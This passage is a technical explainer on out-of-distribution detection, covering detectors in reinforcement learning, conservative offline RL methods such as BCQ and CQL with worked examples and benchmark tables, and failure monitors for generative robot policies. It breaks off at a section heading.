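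These assumptions are partly about unfamiliar data, so training data can't confirm them. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks shows how the first assumption could fail, since its features for dogs were too close to its features for cats. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic, suggesting that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have some of the assumed properties and because the theorems concern the worst case. A detector can be useful without handling every possible distribution, as long as it handles the ones that occur.

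### Inputs altered to look familiar

That defence is weaker when someone chooses the unfamiliar inputs deliberately. An attacker can make small changes to an input until the detector accepts it, and Zhang and colleagues cite work by Inkawhich and others showing that such attacks easily defeat existing detectors. The same work shows that adding a detector gives attackers another component to target. Testing against known attacks gives only limited reassurance, because a stronger attack may appear later. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can get an input past the detector. The proof is simple for nearest-neighbour distance measured directly between images, because moving an image by some distance changes its score by at most that distance. If the detector rejects scores above 6, an image that scores 10 must change by at least 4 to be accepted. Deep features don't come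 with a useful bound like this, because a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features. Researchers can calculate or enforce a bound for some networks, but published certificates generally cover only small pixel changes, and an attacker may make larger ones.

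## Detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The policy influences its own next input, whereas an image classifier has no influence on the next photograph it receives. At step t, the agent is in a state s_t, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, takes an action a_t and arrives in a new state s_{t+1}. The triple (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is a transition, and a trajectory is the sequence of transitions in an episode. The environment's dynamics determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

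A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so errors can accumulate. If a car's policy steers slightly too far left, the next camera view is slightly off-centre, and if training contained few such views, the next error may be larger. By the time the car drifts into states that are easy to recognise as unfamiliar, it may be too late to recover. This feedback can also hide a fault. If the brakes are failing and the policy brakes a little earlier each time the car stops too slowly, every observation may stay within its normal range. A detector that judges each observation separately would then miss the fault.

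An agent's situation can differ from training in its observations, dynamics or task. A sensor fault, such as a dirty lens, alters what the agent observes but not how the world behaves. When the dynamics change, as on an icy road or with a worn motor, the same action has a different result. When the task changes, the reward is different, for example because a delivery robot's drop-off point has moved. Every state and transition could still be exactly as in training, in which case a detector that uses only states and actions can't detect the change.

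In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call sensor faults "sensory" anomalies and changed dynamics "semantic" anomalies, although "semantic" here doesn't refer to new classes. Prashant and colleagues add a case in which the environment is unchanged but the agent has reached a state it rarely visited in training.

### Uncertainty of the policy

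An early approach measured the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. Many agents estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) gave a network ten outputs that each estimated this value, and used their variance as the score. A high score meant the state was unfamiliar. They set the threshold one standard deviation above the average score on the training data. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag 16% of familiar states, which is a lot for a monitor that runs at every step.

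The ensemble detected unfamiliar situations reliably in the two test environments. An alternative that needs less compute, estimating uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of one network, failed. Other researchers have used the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, but entropy can also be high because two actions are equally good.

These scores depend on the state and the action but not on what happens next, so they can't detect when a familiar action has an unexpected result. Prashant and colleagues later tested Sedlmeier and colleagues' method in four simulated environments. Its AUROC averaged 0.83 for rarely visited states but only 0.56 for changes in physical properties such as gravity or mass. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC for such changes was 0.38, worse than chance.

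### Density of states

Another option is to estimate how common each state was in training. Kernel density estimation places a small bump K of width h at each of n familiar states x₁ … x_n and adds the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Kernel density estimation gives a state x the score −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the density estimated from the training states. A high score means the state is unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance also measures unfamiliarity, but it models the training states with a single Gaussian. Kernel density estimation can fit more irregular distributions, but it needs far more data as d, the number of values in a state, grows. Neither method detects a change in dynamics until that change leads to unusual states.

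### Prediction error of a dynamics model

A dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, so its errors can reveal changed dynamics directly. The best-known detector of this kind is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains M networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. As implemented in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector draws K samples from each network and takes the smallest squared error:

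z_t = min over m and k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

A high score means the transition is unfamiliar. Taking the minimum prevents false alarms when an action has several normal outcomes, because one nearby sample is enough to give a low score. It also makes the detector more likely to miss abnormal outcomes, since a stray sample may land close to one.

Suppose a cart's motor normally adds 1.0 to its speed at each step of full throttle, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Familiar speeds average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The motor then weakens and adds only 0.6. When the cart applies full throttle at a speed of 4.0, the dynamics model still predicts a next speed of 5.0, and its three samples are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1.

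| | Healthy motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Speed after | 5.03 | 4.6 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance of the new speed | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| PEDM score | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

A speed of 4.6 is ordinary, and its Mahalanobis distance is far below the average of 1 for familiar data. But the speed is four standard deviations below the prediction, and a healthy motor would produce an error this large only about once in 16,000 steps.

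The example depends on several favourable conditions. If the motor's normal variation were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same shortfall would be less than one standard deviation, and a single transition would give almost no evidence of it. The average of 25 signed errors would still show it, because averaging cuts the variation to 0.1. The detector also needs the action as input. A model given only the speed must allow for both coasting (4.0) and full throttle (5.0), and 4.6 lies between them. If the cart only coasts, the weak motor has no effect, so it cannot be detected.

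### Time-series features

Some faults are visible only over several steps. A smudge on a lens shifts many consecutive readings in the same direction, and each shift may be no larger than ordinary noise. DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, takes the last ten states and computes many statistics for each state variable, such as its median, number of peaks and correlation with its own earlier values. An isolation forest then scores the statistics for each variable, and DEXTER averages the scores. A high average indicates an unfamiliar situation.

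An isolation forest splits data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate one example from the rest. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a random first split between 1 and 20 has a 16/19 chance (about 84%) of isolating the 20. Isolating the 3 takes at least two splits.

To test the detector, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies in noisy environments and then, partway through an episode, made the noise correlated in time. They also used established tests that alter the agent's actions or body mass or apply an outside force. These are AUROCs averaged over all the settings in each group:

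| Anomaly | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Minor changes to actions, mass or force | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Severe changes to actions, mass or force | 0.65 | 0.93 |

PEDM is close to chance on correlated noise but much better on severe changes. DEXTER does worse on severe changes than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the window DEXTER needs, but that would explain slow detection better than why a stronger fault should look more normal.

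### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew released in July 2026, compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing. The state has eight values, including position, velocity and tilt. The policy, which already lands reliably, can fire one of three engines or none. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and tested it on 20 flights for each of nine anomalies, which began at step 166 of 500.

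They compared each score after the onset with the score at the same step of a normal flight with the same random seed, because many scores change during any flight, for instance when the lander touches the ground. One of the eight detectors uses a score based on the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge. It got an AUROC of 0.90 when the later part of a flight was compared with the earlier part, but only 0.54 at matched steps. It also separated the later part of normal flights, which contained no fault, from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.81.

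The table gives the best detector for each anomaly and that detector's average delay in steps. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the maximum.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
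| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect unless they were only delayed. A delayed reading is still a normal state, and the transition between two delayed readings is also normal unless the action has changed in the meantime. The kernel method detected the stuck engine because the lander ended up in unusual states, so this doesn't show that it can identify an engine fault.

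The low result for the main-engine anomaly may be partly due to how the benchmark labels steps. It labels every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the movement is normal. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps, a detector that ranked all the firing steps above normal steps and scored the rest as normal would get an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Detection also depends heavily on how severe the fault is. The AUROC of 0.927 for scaled movements matches the benchmark's result at 2.2 times the normal movement. PEDM's AUROC was 0.826 at 1.6 times and 0.608 at 1.15 times. A modest loss of motor power would probably be closer to the 1.15 case.

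These are the averages over all nine anomalies. The third column shows the share of normal scores that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones. (This swaps the roles of the two groups in the usual FPR95.)

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 5% misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
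| Disagreement between dynamics models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked transitions best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. The delays therefore depend on how many false alarms each threshold allows as well as on the scores, so they don't show that prediction error is inherently slow.

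### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers then tested 15 detectors with ten policies in each of six environments, including three simulated walking robots and a simplified video game. They report choosing the severity of each fault before running any detector, which prevented them from favouring a method. They had to discard many combinations whose severity they couldn't control, and only four anomalies remained in every environment. Three of these corrupt the recorded readings and the fourth is a stuck actuator, so the headline averages are little evidence of how well the detectors recognise changed physics.

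Their own detector, ACTI, uses two dynamics models. One predicts the next state from the current one, and the other predicts backwards. The raw score is

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t),

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities from the forward and backward models. ACTI measures how far i_t is from its normal value at that step of an episode, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. A high average means unfamiliar. The idea was that some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and subtracting would cancel that shared difficulty.

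| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 5% misses | Delay | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 | 222 |
| Error of a single dynamics model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22% | 39 | 14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 61% | 47 | 38 |

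ACTI ranked first, but its backward model didn't help. A version with only the forward model showed no significant difference in AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version over their original design. Averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised AUROC by 0.040 at the middle severity. ACTI's overall lead over PEDM was 0.041, and PEDM's scores weren't averaged, so much of the lead may come from averaging, which could also be added to PEDM.

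Knowing the action raised AUROC by only 0.010. An earlier trial that used one policy and compared scores before and after the fault had suggested a gain of 0.09. The small gain makes sense because these policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the state already indicates the action. In the cart example, such a policy would always use full throttle at a speed of 4.0.

Results were much worse on some of the anomalies outside the main comparison. The anomaly most similar to the weak motor was a fault that shrinks the effect of one action. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on this fault, and PEDM got 0.62. In the video game, ACTI reached 0.89 and PEDM 0.60. None of the 15 detectors uses rewards, so none detected changes to the rewards alone. A cumulative-sum test that did use rewards reached 0.96 for the largest change.

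### A guarantee for transitions

Prashant and colleagues tried to add a guarantee to transition-based detection. They trained five variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and collected the reconstruction errors on normal transitions. The detector sets its threshold at the δ-quantile of these errors and raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach it. They claim that this detects at least a fraction 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions.

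With δ = 0.05, the threshold is at the 5th percentile of normal errors, so about 95% of normal errors reach it. Requiring all five models to agree reduces the alarms, but between 75% and 95% of normal transitions would still trigger one. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. If the five errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% would need a δ of about 0.45, and the claimed detection rate would fall to 55%. If the errors always rose and fell together, δ would have to be 0.95 and the claimed detection rate would be 5%. Neither detection rate is guaranteed, because calibrating on normal transitions alone can't limit how many unfamiliar ones are missed.

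The new detector's score itself is still competitive. Across the four environments, its AUROC averaged 0.75 for changed physical properties, compared with 0.71 for PEDM and 0.58 for DEXTER. For randomly disturbed actions, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.79 for DEXTER and 0.71 for PEDM.

### From simulated faults to real ones

Simulation is useful for finding faults that a detector misses. A detector that can't recognise late readings with clean training data and a single fault is unlikely to recognise them on a real machine, where conditions vary more. Good results in simulation are harder to generalise to real machines. In both studies by Mittag and colleagues, faults begin at a fixed step, continue to the end and never occur together, whereas a real robot may have an intermittent fault in a worn joint and a dirty camera at the same time.

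The sensor faults in these two studies are also less realistic than the engine faults, because the researchers edited the readings after the flight and the policy never acted on the edited values. A real lander with delayed readings would steer by old information and might start to swing or crash. That could make the fault easier to detect, but possibly only once the lander was already losing control.

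Neither study reports how often the faults led to failure, so a detector scores the same for detecting a disturbance the policy handles easily as for detecting one that causes a crash. Sedlmeier and colleagues did find that their agents earned less reward as uncertainty rose, but only in their two small environments.

The delays would probably also be longer in practice, because most operators would need a much stricter threshold. In the six-environment study, nearly all the detectors flagged about 5% of normal steps, or about 50 in a normal episode of 1,000 steps.

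## Avoiding actions that the training data do not cover

A policy can fail in an ordinary state by choosing an unusual action. This is the main difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as driving logs or hospital charts, and can't try out actions for itself. An OOD action is one that appears rarely or never in the record for the current state. The record comes from a behaviour policy, written β here, which may be a human driver, an older controller or a mixture of several.

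### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the action value Q(s, a), or the total future reward expected after action a in state s, trains a network towards the target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward and the next state come from the record. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including those that nobody took, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it dangerous offline.

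Suppose one recorded action is worth 1.0 and the network estimates it correctly. Ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. There is an 82% chance that at least one unrecorded action has a higher estimate than the recorded one. If the action with the highest estimate is chosen from all eleven, its estimate averages 1.59 and its true value averages 0.18.

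The errors don't have to be normal or independent for this to happen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that when m actions have the same true value and their estimates are right on average, with a mean squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is 0.33. The proposed remedy uses one set of weights to pick the action and another to evaluate it. In the example, a second, independent network would correctly value the unrecorded actions at 0 on average, but the first network would still pick one of them 82% of the time.

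Because the target for one state contains the estimate for the next, errors also spread to earlier states. If taking the maximum adds 0.5 at each step and γ is 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 50. An agent that could interact with the environment would try the overrated action, get little reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent cannot collect the data needed to correct the error.

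Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated this effect with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one agent's actions generated the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Expert data didn't help, because an agent trained on a million expert transitions soon learned to take non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated.

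### Allowing only familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' solution, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the policy can consider. It chooses an action as follows:

1. A variational autoencoder trained on the record generates n actions that are likely in the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each of them by at most Φ, to find slightly better actions nearby.
3. A value network picks the one with the highest estimate.

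The training targets use the same restricted set of actions and combine two value networks' estimates, with more weight on the lower estimate. In the worked example, an accurate generator with Φ = 0 would produce only the recorded action, so the ten bad estimates would never be used.

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the recorded behaviour. With a very large n and no limit on the adjustment, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Settings in between let it improve on the people or programs that produced the data. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained it on an expert's data in which 30% of actions were random and the rest were noisy, it strongly outperformed the noisy expert. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all their tasks, though plain imitation was better when the data came from an expert without added noise. A version for discrete actions also beat the earlier algorithms on Atari games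 in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

The restriction's effectiveness depends on how accurately the generator reproduces the actions in the data. For example, if some drivers in the data pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, a generator that averages the two may produce a path straight into the obstacle.

The correction can also come after training. *CDSA* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2024) learns the direction in which the density of the recorded data increases, then uses it to shift the actions that a trained policy proposes. The method works with different policies, but small shifts may not be enough if the policy has learned to prefer actions far from the recorded data.

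### Lowering the values of uncovered actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available and changes the estimates instead, so it needs no separate model of past behaviour. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive its penalty from a simple idea, which is to lower the average value of actions drawn from some distribution μ. Doing only this would lower the recorded actions too, so they subtract the average value of those:

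α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)])

Here α sets the strength and E means an average over the named distribution. The distribution μ should concentrate on actions with high estimates, because a policy would choose those. Kumar and colleagues therefore let μ maximise E_μ[Q] + H(μ), where H is the entropy, which keeps μ from settling on a single action. The solution is the softmax of the action values:

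μ(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Taking the logarithm gives log μ(a) = Q(s, a) − log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)). The entropy is minus the average of this, or log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − E_μ[Q]. Adding E_μ[Q] cancels the last term, so the penalty becomes

α · (log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − E_β[Q(s, a)]),

averaged over the states in the record. Its slope with respect to each action value is α(μ(a) − β(a)). Training therefore lowers an action whose softmax share exceeds its share of the record, and raises the others. With α = 1 and one step of size 1, and leaving out the ordinary loss:

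| | Recorded action | Overrated, unrecorded | Other, unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax share μ | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Share of the record β | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate after | 1.76 | 1.33 | −0.09 |

The recorded action now has the highest estimate. The ordinary loss will pull that estimate back towards 1.0, but there are no data to pull the other two back up.

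For a fixed μ, the penalty and the ordinary squared-error loss balance where

Q(s, a) = y − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1).

An action ten times as frequent under μ as in the record ends up 9α below its target, and one half as frequent ends up 0.5α above it. When μ is the policy, the average reduction over the policy's actions is never negative. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) identifies this average as the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. CQL thus gives a lower bound on the policy's average value if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, but it can still overrate individual actions.

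The proof is of limited use here because it assumes that every action has some probability under β, which excludes completely unrecorded actions. Kumar and colleagues also leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

Their measurements are more persuasive. Using three datasets from the hopping robot, they subtracted the reward each policy earned from the value its method had predicted. A positive difference is an overestimate.

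| Method | Half-trained policy | Mixed policies | Half-trained and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7 | −11 | −43 |
| CQL without the term for recorded actions | −157 | −23 | −151 |
| BEAR, which keeps the policy near the record | 4 | 1,399 | 66 |
| Lowest of 20 value networks | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| Lowest of 2 value networks | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |

CQL was the only method with no overestimates. In the wider tests, it did about as well as earlier methods on data from a single policy, and much better on mixtures. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 roughly an expert, it scored 110.5 on a mixture of random and expert hopping, where no other method exceeded 11.1. Kumar and colleagues also say that only CQL improved on plain imitation in tasks with a robotic hand, but in their own results on one pen-turning dataset, imitation scored 56.9 and the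 two versions of CQL scored 39.2 and 40.3.

### What the resemblance to energy means

The term log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) is the negative of Liu and colleagues' energy score, with action values in place of logits. In physics, −log Σ exp(−Eₐ) is the free energy, at a temperature of 1, of a system whose possible states have energies Eₐ. If the energy of an action is −Q(s, a), as *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) describes for related methods, the CQL term is a negative free energy. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable temperature. The penalty falls mostly on the highest estimates when the temperature is low and spreads over all the sampled actions when it is high.

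With discrete actions, CQL's penalty for a recorded action a is log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a). This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts the recorded action, with the action values as its logits. *SQIL* (2019) uses the same loss for behavioural cloning, or plain imitation. CQL is therefore Q-learning plus imitation, with α setting the amount of imitation. Adding a constant to every action value in a state leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the ordinary Q-learning loss determines the overall level of the values.

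The free energy computed from action values is not a reliable detector of unfamiliar actions. It combines the values of all the actions in a state, so it can't identify which one is unfamiliar. It also depends on how much reward is available. A familiar state with two action values of −5 has an energy of 4.3, while an unfamiliar state with two estimates of 10 has an energy of −10.7. Because lower energy is supposed to indicate familiarity, the energy score would rank the unfamiliar state as more familiar. The log-sum-exp term in conservative Q-learning (CQL), on its own, also raises the energy of familiar inputs, which is the opposite of what energy fine-tuning does.

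*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an energy score to judge how familiar a state is. For a policy that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the distribution's standard deviations. A higher score means a more familiar state, on the reasoning that training widens the distribution in states the policy visits often. This seems fragile, because a common state with only one good action would get a low score.

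### Penalising disagreement

Another cautious method uses an ensemble of value networks. The policy maximises their average estimate minus λ times the standard deviation, where λ sets the degree of caution. If five networks value an unrecorded action at 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1. With λ = 1, the action scores 0.5 and loses to the recorded action, which scores 1.0. A mistake that all five networks share would add no penalty. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty earlier, by choosing low-uncertainty actions for the training targets.

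An ensemble can fail badly. Kumar and colleagues got huge overestimates with 20 networks, although they tested only the networks' lowest estimate, not a tuned penalty.

### Scoring actions directly

CQL's balance point contains the ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s), where π is the learned policy and β is the distribution of actions in the record. This ratio can also serve as a score, which is high when the policy takes an action more often than it appears in the record. Likelihood ratios are hard to use for images because the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown. Here the comparison distribution is the policy, which is known, so only β needs estimating. By the Neyman-Pearson argument, the ratio is then the best test of whether an action came from the policy or from the record.

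A classifier can estimate such a ratio without modelling either distribution. *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the best classifier for distinguishing samples from p and q outputs C = p/(p + q), so C/(1 − C) equals p/q. An output of 0.9 means a ratio of 9. However, the ratio measures a change in behaviour, not a lack of data. If the policy takes a rare action as often as it appears in the record, the ratio is 1, even if the value estimate rests on two examples.

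*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) applies the ratio to whole state-action pairs, comparing how often each one occurs under the policy and in the training data. If a pair is missing from the data, the ratio is undefined and the method sets it to zero. This removes the pair from any weighted average, so the method never extrapolates to it.

Energy can also score actions if a model is trained for that purpose. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns an energy to each combination of state, action and next state, and cuts off imagined trajectories when the energy is too high. On data from a simulated running robot, the energy correlated with the model's prediction error (0.79). That test created unfamiliar samples by adding noise to familiar ones, so the result may not hold for the plausible-looking actions that a policy would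 choose.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model instead. Their method, DOSER, adds noise to a proposed action, has the model restore it given the state, and flags the action if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. They object that CQL and similar methods penalise useful new actions along with harmful ones. DOSER therefore predicts the state that a flagged action would lead to. It treats the action as harmful if that state is unfamiliar, or is worth less than the one the best of ten familiar actions would lead to. It gives other flagged actions a bonus.

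Wang and colleagues also compared their detector with an ensemble of dynamics models in a one-dimensional navigation task, where the ensemble often accepted actions that were not in the training data. They attribute this to the ensemble's failure to distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the environment. But the models may have learned that a step of a given length moves the agent by that length, in which case their predictions agreed because they were correct.

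These are average scores over nine simulated walking and running tasks:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 77.6 |
| A2PR, the best earlier method in the comparison | 93.0 |
| DOSER, penalising every flagged action | 91.6 |
| DOSER, penalising only harmful ones | 92.1 |
| DOSER, with the bonus | 93.2 |

Separating good unfamiliar actions from bad ones improved DOSER's score by 1.6 points, which is modest for a method that needs a dynamics model and a second diffusion model. DOSER's much larger lead over CQL can't come from this step, and the CQL figures come from earlier publications. As with images, when the noise is heavy, reconstruction error can be low for an input halfway between two familiar groups, so the input looks normal. For example, driving straight at an obstacle could look normal if some recorded drivers passed it on the left and others on the right. DOSER draws its noise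 levels at random, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

A better detector does not necessarily produce a better policy. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) tests whether it does by comparing several density models, both as detectors and as part of a policy learner, including on medical data. Its policies achieved competitive rewards and outperformed existing clinical methods on clinical measures.

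Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce CQL's pessimism without a detector. Their targets use several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, which keeps the values closer to those of the behaviour policy. They report consistently better results than single-step methods.

### What caution costs

Suppose 98% of the recorded actions in some state are worth 1 and the other 2% are worth 2. The episode ends after one action, and the values are known exactly, so there is no estimation error to guard against. CQL's policy then maximises its average reward minus α times its chi-square divergence from the distribution of recorded actions. With α = 0.1, it takes the better action only 12% of the time. If that action made up half of the record, the policy would take it every time with the same α.

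The penalty depends on an action's share of the record, not on its number of examples. An action that makes up 2% of a million recorded choices has 20,000 examples, which is usually plenty for estimating its value. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their bound falls as the dataset grows, so someone with a large record can justify lowering it.

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of limit on the policy. The first restricts how far its distribution may move from the behaviour policy β, which makes performance depend on the overall quality of past behaviour. The second restricts which actions are allowed at all. If β takes the better action between 1% and 5% of the time, a rule that allows any action with a share above 1% would let the policy take it every time, while a 5% cut-off would exclude it.

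These methods also fail to avoid actions that are both common and dangerous. A log might record 10,000 cars at a stop sign, of which 90% roll through and 10% stop. If rolling through saves a few seconds and causes a crash once in 100,000 times, the log has a 91% chance of containing no crash. Without a crash, the recorded rewards favour rolling through. BCQ would generate it as a candidate and pick it. The members of an ensemble would agree on its value, because they all learned from the same 9,000 examples. DOSER would not flag it, and so would never check where it leads. CQL would even raise its value if the policy took it less often than the drivers did. No measure of how well the data cover an action can correct the estimated value, but more logs with crashes in them would lower it if the reward penalises crashes.

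## Predicting robot failures during operation

Many robot policies learn by imitation, from recordings of people guiding the robot through a task. They are often generative models that turn random noise into a movement plan, using diffusion or a related technique called flow matching. At each decision, the policy takes the latest camera images and joint positions and samples a plan for the next few steps, often 8 or 16. The robot executes the first part of the plan, then the policy samples a new one.

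Random sampling makes these policies harder to monitor. People demonstrate a task in different ways, and a good policy reproduces that variety. As with ensembles, a monitor based on how much the samples differ would therefore raise false alarms whenever several different plans would work.

### Agreement between successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that uses a check called STAC to compare each plan with the one before it. If a plan covers 16 steps and the robot executes 8 before planning again, the old and new plans overlap for 8 steps. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the shared steps. It adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95% quantile of totals from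 successful runs.

In this simplified example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the distance is the change in the share of plans that go left.

| Old plans going left | New plans going left | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Both options are still open |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | The policy settled on the left |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | The policy switched sides |

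In the last row, the plans within each batch agree perfectly, so their spread would give no warning. The second row shows a weakness of STAC. Settling on one option is normal, but it still adds to the total. Römer and colleagues blame this for STAC's poor results in their tests, where it flagged 9% to 49% of failures on three simulated tasks with several valid options.

STAC also can't detect failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. A robot that stalls or puts an object in the wrong place can produce plans that agree with each other throughout.

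### A separate check on progress

To catch these consistent failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as fine or failing. With GPT-4o as the model, a reply took 14 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a stalled robot needs less urgent attention than an erratic one. The video is important, since GPT-4o flagged every run of a box-closing task as failing when given only a single image.

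Sentinel raises an alarm if either check does. The box-closing task uses two simulated mobile robots, and its failures are mostly erratic. In the other task, a real mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. Each cell gives the share of failed runs flagged, then the share of successful runs flagged.

| Task | STAC | Progress check | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
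| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

In the box test, adding the progress check roughly doubled the false alarms and caught only one more failure in a hundred. The check was much more useful in simulated tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted off. STAC caught 44% of those failures and Sentinel caught 93%, though Sentinel's false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

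### Requiring two signs of trouble

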